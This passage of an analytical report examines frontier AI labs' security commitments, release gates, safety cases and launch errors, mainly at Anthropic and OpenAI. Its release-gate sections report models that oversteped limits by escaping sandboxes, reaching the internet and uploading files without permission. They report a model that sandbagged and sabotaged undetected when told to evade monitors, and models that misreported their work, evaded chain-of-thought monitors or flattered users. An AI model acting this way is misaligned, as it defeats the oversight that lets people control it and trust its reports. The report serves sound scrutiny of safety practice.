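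Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating it, so that it no longer required robustness against theft by employees with any access to systems that process the weights. The day after activation, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that the company had quietly weakened its own standard in order to meet it. He reported that Anthropic considered the change minor.

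The amended policy classifies insiders as "basic" or "sophisticated" by their access, regardless of skill. A junior researcher who can request temporary access to the relevant systems counts as sophisticated and is therefore out of scope, while a skilled hacker in the accounts department counts as basic.

Whether this is minor depends on how many people can make that request, which Anthropic did not disclose. The company has a fair point if it is a few dozen, but if it is most of the technical staff, the exclusion covers most of the people who could easily steal the weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how small this group should be, and some wanted it in the low tens. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. SL3 explicitly includes insiders, so ASL-3 now requires less than SL3 in this respect.

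In practice, these employees need a second person's approval like everyone else, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defenses against them. But it dropped the requirement that those defenses be good enough. A company may have a sound reason to drop a security requirement it can't meet, but people would expect to hear that reason before the model launches.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticizes Anthropic for not publicly defining ASL-4 in its May 2025 policy. The company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

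Another dispute concerns the cloud companies whose machines hold the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. ASL-3 requires protection against corporate spies, so on this reading Anthropic has to withstand theft by the companies that host its models, and the post argues that it probably can't. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments too and had made no exceptions. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including access restrictions and code review by several people. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the contracts and technical details are private.

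### What applies since February 2026

The policy rewrite that dropped Anthropic's pause pledge also changed how the company handles future security. According to GovAI, the new policy still requires security controls, along with access controls and classifiers that block dangerous answers. At the threshold for automated AI research, however, Anthropic commits only to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades publicly. One goal is to start ambitious research projects aimed at unprecedented security. The company says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

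Anthropic could not honestly promise to stop a determined state from stealing its model weights if nobody knew how, and an achievable goal may well produce more work than an impossible promise. But a threshold was meant to make stronger security a condition of going ahead. A lab that misses a roadmap goal suffers some embarrassment and can still train the next model.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the others

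OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Many of its controls resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, monitors and logs access to them, and requires more than one person to approve that access. It screens and trains its staff, limits how fast authorized people can query a model's internal numbers, and runs models in sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict outbound connections by default.

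The main difference is that OpenAI does not name the attackers these controls should stop. Anthropic says a criminal gang would probably fail to steal its weights, and one can at least ask whether that is true. A list of controls without such a claim is almost impossible to fail, because a lab can have every control on it and still have its weights stolen.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. According to METR, its framework recommends SL2 for models that pass its first thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. Google DeepMind therefore recommends weaker security than Anthropic requires for models that could help with biological weapons. RAND's SL2 does not cover theft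 by insiders, such as the engineer Thiergart mentioned who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google.

Google DeepMind also says the whole frontier AI field must adopt SL4. RAND expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. A lab that makes these sacrifices alone falls behind, as a lab that delays does in the race models. Meta's framework also has an escape clause, since at the highest risk level Meta promises protection against theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

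The labs make their firmest promises about criminals, who are relatively easy to keep out. Against states, they offer recommendations, public goals and commitments that depend on what others do. Yet they plan for theft by states because of the danger posed by their most capable models. The claim that labs will become more rigorous in time therefore holds only if their promises get firmer as the models improve.

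OpenAI's timetable also slipped. In the 2025 text that METR quotes, the company said it had no models at its "Critical" threshold and expected to update its framework before it did. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it had early evidence that Astra might cross that threshold.

### What anyone outside has checked

Anthropic listed four outside certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards for information security. OpenAI has those two as well. Auditors award them after checking that a company has suitable controls and follows them. The auditors would probably catch a lab that falsely claimed to log access to its systems, but they do not determine whether a skilled gang could steal the weights.

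Anthropic also hired outsiders to audit the first design of its ASL-3 controls. It said that they had made important suggestions, but it did not publish the audits with its report. The company decides for itself whether it meets the standard. When it activated the controls, it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to them. The public can be fairly sure that both labs run serious security programs, but it has to rely on the labs' own claims that most thieves would fail.

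Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, are a more direct test. *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* (Rai, September 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report about one such test at OpenAI. Researchers at Hacktron AI, a security startup, used Anthropic's Claude to look for weaknesses and found a flaw in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's community forum. The login tokens they obtained through it also worked for ChatGPT and for GitHub, where companies store code. They got into one employee's ChatGPT account and a private OpenAI code repository, and proved their access by proposing a change to the code. They did not explore sensitive information, and OpenAI fixed the flaws after an internal review.

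OpenAI deserves credit for inviting people to look for flaws, and nothing in the account suggests that they got near any weights. Still, a login taken from a public forum should not give access to a company's private code. RAND's SL1, the level meant to stop amateur attackers, already includes the principle that each account gets only the access it needs. One failure does not show that the whole company is at that level, but a criminal could have found the same flaw and would not have reported it.

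Some material also got out without hackers. The same week, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had uploaded a file to the internet without the user's permission so that the model could cite it. Rai also lists a case of agents working together using public file-hosting services to exchange files. OpenAI did not present either case as a leak of weights, but both suggest that a lab has to treat its own models as possible insiders, as Thiergart had recommended a year earlier. Anthropic's definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders, by contrast, were written for employees.

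### Whether labs guard only what their frameworks name

One explanation for this is that labs protect whatever their frameworks cover and leave ordinary operations weaker. The forum case fits this well, because frameworks cover weights at length and the researchers got in through a discussion board.

A more innocent explanation, however, is that weights are a few very large files that most staff never need to copy, while code and know-how are spread widely. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's method to the techniques that make models better and found 44 ways for an attacker to get at them. A spy may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A limit on outbound data does little to stop this, since even at 1 megabyte per second a spy could copy out a one-gigabyte code repository in about 17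 minutes. Protecting such knowledge against leading states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and remote work, which researchers would hate.

The frameworks also cover more than the explanation assumes. Anthropic's controls extend to laptops, suppliers and code changes. In its framework, OpenAI promises sandboxes with restricted outbound connections, but in July 2026 its agents escaped their test environment and reached the internet. According to Rai, OpenAI responded with more isolated sandboxes, tighter internet access and controls on access to model weights. A written commitment to a safeguard therefore doesn't ensure that it works, and in this case OpenAI improved it after a near miss.

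The forum case also does not show that the weights are any safer than the code. Bug hunters mostly test what they can reach from the internet, so they find flaws there, and there is no comparable public record of attempts to steal a lab's weights. A weakness in ordinary operations can also give a thief a first step toward the weights. Anthropic expects a thief to start with an employee's device, a supplier, an office or a badly configured server, and then work toward the weights.

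Attackers are also getting better tools. The Hacktron researchers had Claude's help, and OpenAI believes that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. The roughly ten non-state groups that ASL-3 isn't meant to stop can already build new attacks from such flaws. If models give many ordinary criminal groups the same ability, the controls of May 2025 will stop fewer of the attackers they were built for. A group that stole the weights of such a model could then use it to attack another lab.

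## Staged release gates and what they have stopped

A thief can steal a model as soon as training ends, but other outsiders get access only when the lab releases it. Labs often release their strongest models in stages, first to a small group and later more widely. A release gate between two stages is the most obvious place for a worrying test result to change what a lab does.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

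In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI says it bases its risk assessments on tests of the model, outside research, expert advice, experience with models already in use, monitoring after release and, where relevant, investigations of serious incidents. Assessments of a new model have to rely mostly on the tests, since nobody has used it much yet.

Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI gives this evidence to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders from different departments. The group recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares 2025 policies, describes similar arrangements at other labs. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent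 body that elects some of its directors. Google DeepMind takes them to internal safety councils.

The people who can reject an advisory group's advice are also responsible for revenue, and they lose the most from a delay when the model is unusually good. Their power to reject advice isn't a flaw in itself, because someone has to decide and the group can be wrong.

A gate can let a model through, let it through with some features removed, send it back for more work or stop it for good. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI also promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this could allow development to resume once the safeguards were described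 in writing, even if they hadn't been built. However, the framework separately requires safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee still have roles.

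During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, the company has disconnected its frontier-model training environments from the live internet and keeps them behind several layers of isolation. It has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. This shutoff mechanism is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team never wrote its own shutdown procedure.

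Once employees get the model, it can reach more of the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. Isolation then helps less, so OpenAI relies more on live monitoring and on alignment, meaning the model's tendency to do what people intend. Release outside the company later adds far more users, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

The employee stage has already exposed failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Employees saw new kinds of failure, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This is how staged release should work, but it also means that the model had passed the earlier tests with flaws nobody had looked for.

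OpenAI has since tightened its requirements for giving employees access to a model. Its 2025 framework already required safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes two additions made with Astra. A model must now pass alignment tests before any internal use, and access is then restricted for a period before employees in general can use it as a coding agent. These changes address a gap, since a model that can hack is dangerous even before customers have access to it. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

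### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. Because a test score shows only how a model did on a test, a safety case must include an explanation of why that result would make the model safe, and critics can challenge any step of it.

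Suppose a lab claims that a model in training cannot reach the internet. Its safety case might list every route out, the setting that blocks each route, and the results of attempts to get past that setting. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, the part of a network that looks up addresses. A reviewer would have had a fair chance of noticing if DNS was missing from such a list, but little chance of spotting the gap from a summary like "sandbox tests passed".

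OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* eight days after that incident. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

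*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Anthropic's 2025 policy also called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

The guidelines are fairly concrete, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports:

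- People and AI agents check the training data for tasks that reward cheating, and the automated graders penalize models that exploit loopholes.
- Developers use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandboxes and fix whatever they find.
- The lab stores records of what agents did in a form nobody can alter afterwards.
- A live monitor alerts someone on call and can pause a run automatically.
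- Developers track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.

Another recommendation is that graders should not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This is because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing.

OpenAI's advice, addressed to itself and its peers, covered only reinforcement learning. By November, according to ITHome, OpenAI was using a safety-case process that required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and it accepted that this would slow its releases. If the process works as described, OpenAI turned advice into a requirement quickly, in under two months.

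### What a clean record is worth

A lab could have all these procedures and still approve every model. Suppose, for illustration, that one finished model in five is unsafe to release, and that a strict gate stops all the unsafe models while a lax gate stops none. The strict gate would still have a 51% chance of approving the first three models, so an outsider who saw three approvals could barely tell which kind of gate the lab had. The chance of it approving the first ten is only 11%, so ten straight approvals would start to suggest that the gate is lax.

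If only one model in fifty is unsafe, a strict gate has an 82% chance of approving ten in a row. An outsider can't interpret a run of approvals without knowing how dangerous the models were, and most of that information comes from the lab.

A single stopped release is more informative than an approval because it shows that the gate does sometimes stop a model. But the lab may have had other reasons to stop, and it may have lost very little by doing so. The cases below are therefore best judged by what the lab found, what it changed and how long the change delayed the release.

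### What the gate did to Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. It paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. About eleven days later, some Astra training and testing had met the new standards, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting for upgrades, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm.

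Meanwhile OpenAI kept testing Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra got V8 to run code of its choosing much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

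OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers got it first and other paying customers would follow, but users on the free tier or the cheapest plan would not get access. The public version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Vetted security professionals can gradually get looser limits through a program called Daybreak, according to Standart's Bulgarian report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

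The gate stopped much internal work for some weeks and removed a capability that many customers would have paid for. It did not delay the model for long, since the launch came only 27 days after OpenAI's first suspicion. The staged rollout also left little time to learn from the first group, because most paying users were due to get Astra within days.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is debatable. Work that met the new controls continued after 7 August. That is consistent with the 2025 text if those controls amounted to Critical-standard safeguards, or if the halt applied only once OpenAI was sure of the rating. OpenAI decided both points itself while preparing another version of the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the revision as an admission that the rulebook was out of date.

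Another worrying result did not stop the launch. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed, and it sometimes committed sabotage without being caught. In Astra's favor, OpenAI cited a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol.

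*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on LessWrong, disputes this reassurance and suggests that some of the better behavior may be a warning sign. A model that recognizes tests can behave well during them and differently elsewhere. OpenAI accepts that this limits what it can conclude from its results.

The 2025 framework has a sensible rule for models that might hold back in capability tests. OpenAI must find a way around the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Assuming the worst about hacking means rating the model Critical and adding safeguards, but assuming the worst about alignment would mean not releasing the model at all. A lab that wants to launch therefore has to trust evidence of alignment that it knows is getting weaker.

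### The model OpenAI scrapped and the one it sold instead

The clearest stop so far came on 28 September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the public information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorization. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem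 may not fix the underlying problem.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the shelving. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It was also easier to talk into answering forbidden requests, so OpenAI made it refuse high-risk requests more readily.

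The replacement was worse than the model already on sale at mentioning known obstacles, which is awkward for OpenAI because it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over how that model reported on its work. The replacement may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI may have judged this fault minor. thezvi is less charitable and thinks level scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests get more misleading as models improve.

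GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches that threshold if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The framework requires only stronger security controls at this threshold, so the rating was no reason to block a launch as long as those controls were in place. OpenAI says it also increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment.

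| Model | Finding | Decision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, in development | Possibly Critical in hacking | Internal work paused until it met stricter controls | 27 days from the finding to release |
| GPT-6 Astra, at release | Critical in hacking, harder to monitor | Released without its most advanced hacking features | 2 days after the rating |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Weak at staying within its authority and at reporting its work | Scrapped | Successor released 50 days later |
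| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in hacking, High in self-improvement, even better at evading monitors | Released with stricter refusals | None reported |

### Safety, or just a better product

An agent that exceeds its authority and misreports what it did is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra even without a safety framework.

Cost may have mattered too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra and reports a score 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A company gives up less by scrapping a model when a cheaper and better one is on the way. OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model, in the meantime. The stated reason may still be true, but an outsider can't tell how much of the decision it explains.

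OpenAI gave a similar mixture of reasons in July 2025, when it delayed releasing a model whose weights would be public. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company needed more safety checks because it could never take the weights back. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reported that the vice-president for research called the model phenomenal but said his team wanted more time to perfect it. A delay could serve both purposes.

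The limits on Astra's hacking features are better evidence that the gate responds to danger. They protect outsiders, and OpenAI gave something up by imposing them, because security firms want those features. The decline in monitorability hardly bothers customers and harms no one immediately, and OpenAI released two models in a row despite it. With so few cases, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the gate responds mainly to customers and to harms people can easily picture.

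### Restrictions with other causes

A limited launch is weak evidence that a lab's own release gate is strict, unless a known test result led to the limits. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Google's Gemini 4 Argon also started with restricted access. Such restrictions still reduce the number of people who can misuse a model.

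Claude Fable 5 had already passed Anthropic's release gate and launched when its suspension of about 18 days began. The suspension could be evidence that someone was able to withdraw a model after release, which is useful, but it doesn't count as a launch that the gate prevented.

Outsiders also need the safety report in time to judge the release decision. Critics complained that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card, although the related GPT-5.4 Thinking had one. OpenAI published Astra's card on launch day but revised its account of the alignment tests six days later. It clarified which tests it had constructed after training and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Staff may well have known this when they approved the launch, but anyone deciding during those six days whether to trust Astra with their accounts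 did not have the fuller warning.

### What a promise to stop adds

METR compared lab policies and found that they generally set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's promise to pause was the best-known example until the company dropped it in February 2026, saying it might be unable to build some of the safeguards alone.

The objection is that a promise to stop matters most when a lab badly wants to continue. If the lab drops the promise because keeping it would be hard, the promise is gone in the cases it was made for. Anthropic's leaders would now have to argue for a pause in the middle of a race, with no earlier decision to point to.

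Written promises have not predicted behavior very well, however. OpenAI had a halt clause, yet Astra reached customers two days after it was rated Critical. Anthropic had dropped its pledge but later delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch, says Anthropic described this decision as independent of any security incident. If so, it suggests that a lab can slow down without a pledge or a fresh accident, though the only evidence of Anthropic's motive is its own statement.

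On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all developers agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). It cited the competitive ground it had lost by pausing its own training in September, and argued that common standards would let a lab be careful without falling behind. The proposal left open who would enforce the standards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) points out that even the outside assessors OpenAI had taken on that month are not responsible for checking whether it keeps its own commitments.

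The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

OpenAI suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Thirteen days earlier, it had released a model better than its predecessor at evading monitors.

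## Launch errors, and how to tell whether they are becoming rarer

Most of the mistakes that reach a lab's customers don't involve hacking or weapons. For example, a new model flatters people, or a server sends requests to the wrong machines. These mistakes are worth studying because labs often explain them publicly and promise changes, so outsiders can later check whether the same kind of error happened again.

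### Four launches and what followed them

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fueled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI blamed several changes that had each looked good on their own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

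OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests before launch measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI considered this but launched the update because users in a trial had liked it. Such a trial is a poor way to detect flattery, since people tend to enjoy being flattered.

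OpenAI began rolling out the update on a Thursday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and the company started withdrawing the update on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat bad behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler agreed that the company should have had such tests but wondered what they would have shown.

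A later and sillier fault was ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that its use rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which apparently didn't worry OpenAI much. It rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and some users complained of goblins in almost every conversation. OpenAI found that the word was especially common when users chose a "Nerdy" personality, and it removed a training reward that had favored such words. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, so the problem recurred in that model.

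The goblins came from another training reward with an effect nobody wanted, and they lasted through several releases. They were harmless, and OpenAI could reasonably decide not to delay a launch for them, but a test for sycophancy could not have caught them.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and took away its older models at the same time. The autoswitcher, which picks the version of GPT-5 that answers each request, then failed for part of the day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", Altman wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). The next day he announced that OpenAI would adjust the autoswitcher, make it clearer which model was answering, and let paying customers go back to GPT-4o (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

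The company had also failed to find out what its customers wanted. According to Platformer, it had assumed that almost everyone would welcome an upgrade. OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco* excerpts an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day.

Eleven months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and rearranged its desktop app "in one bold move", as OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux put it, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. People had trouble finding their chats, and some tasks that used several agents worked worse. OpenAI again responded within about a day and promised to put things back. It notices quickly when customers are angry, but it seems to have forgotten the lesson about sudden changes in less than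 a year.

Anthropic took longer to notice its own problems. Some users complained from early August 2025 that Claude had got worse, but the company couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. It found three bugs, which *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes in unusual detail. One sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server, and a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

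The third bug had a longer history. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the software that prepares code for Google's AI chips, and removing it exposed users to that fault.

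Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

In April 2026 Anthropic explained another decline, this time in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March it shipped a bug: once a session had sat idle for over an hour, Claude kept forgetting its earlier reasoning for the rest of that session. On 16 April the company told the model to keep most final answers under 100 words, which made the model's code worse.

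Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first, and the company again found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation. In a narrow sense, it may still have kept its promise of September 2025, because the systems that run the model were working properly and the faults were in the product built around it. But users had again noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. When Anthropic finally ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop caused by the word limit.

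Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, had also found signs of the decline. She analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching it. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, though the symptoms match closely. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the same version as customers, test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions broadly, and roll out risky changes gradually.

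| Fault | Start | Fix or withdrawal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| GPT-5: autoswitcher | 7 August 2025 | By 8 August | 1 or less |
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: dropped words | 26 August 2025 | 4 or 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 17 |
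| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: forgetting | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: word limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Going by these dates, Anthropic was no faster in 2026 than in 2025, but three faults a year are far too few to show a trend. The cut in reasoning was also a deliberate choice, which Anthropic had explained to users and was slow to reverse.

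### Why a count of errors can mislead

Even a full list of the errors a lab recorded would not show whether errors were becoming rarer, because its length depends on how much the lab does and how hard it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab records 10 errors in one million runs and its checks detect 30% of all errors. The next year it records 20 errors in two million runs, but its checks now detect 90%. A newspaper could accurately report that recorded errors had doubled, even though the actual error rate had fallen by two-thirds, from about 33 to about 11 per million runs.

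To estimate the true rate, divide the recorded errors by the share detected, and then by the number of runs:

true rate = recorded errors / (share detected × runs)

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 2 million |
| Recorded errors | 10 | 20 |
| Share detected | 30% | 90% |
| Estimated true errors | 33 | 22 |
| True errors per million runs | 33 | 11 |

The true rate has fallen by two thirds. If it had stayed at 33 per million, the lab would have recorded about 60 errors in the second year.

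Dividing recorded errors by the number of runs alone gives 10 per million in both years, which hides the improvement. It can also hide an increase in errors. If the lab had detected 90% of errors in the first year and only 30% in the second, the same records would mean that the true rate had tripled from 11 to 33 per million.

The share of errors detected is hard to measure because nobody can count the errors they missed. A lab can estimate it by planting known faults and seeing how many its checks catch. Anthropic did something similar with a single bug, giving its automated code reviewer the change that had caused the forgetting bug, along with the surrounding code. The reviewer found the bug when running on Claude Opus 4.7 but missed it on the older Opus 4.6. Repeating the exercise with 200 old bugs would give a usable estimate, though probably one that is too high, since bugs someone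 has already found tend to be easier to find than the rest.

### What labs publish

For an outsider to do this calculation, a lab would have to publish three figures for each period: the number of errors it recorded under a fixed definition, the number of runs or releases in which they could have occurred, and the share of all errors it thinks it detected. It would also have to separate errors by severity, because otherwise an unwanted mention of a goblin would count as much as a deleted file.

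Labs publish the most about outages. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) gives the times of an incident on 16 June, the models involved and an error rate of about 10%. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Issues* (2026), the company's regular availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so customers cannot use them to see how reliable one model has been. OpenAI does explain big failures. *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) relays the company's account of a 211-minute outage on 21 November, after routine maintenance knocked out two copies of a database at once.

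But an estimate of the share of errors detected matters least for outages, which customers notice, and much more for quiet declines in quality. Anthropic's 2025 account comes closest to a proper record of such a decline, since it gives the share of requests sent to the wrong servers on each platform, which was less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Anthropic didn't say how many requests there were, however, and neither company's account estimates how many similar errors its checks miss.

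### What pushes the number up

If a lab stays as careful as before, and each release has the same small chance of a mistake, then releasing ten times as often will lead to about ten times as many mistakes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days in April 2026.

The systems that serve models have also become harder to check. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it through its own service and two cloud companies. If it offered five models, a change could fail in up to 45 combinations of model, chip and sales channel. One change can also hide a fault in another. Two unrelated experiments kept Anthropic's staff from reproducing the forgetting bug, even when they tested the version that customers had.

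The effect of AI-written code is less clear. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's technology chief had announced a goal of doubling output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging. By the end, the average active developer was making 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement, and the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-written.

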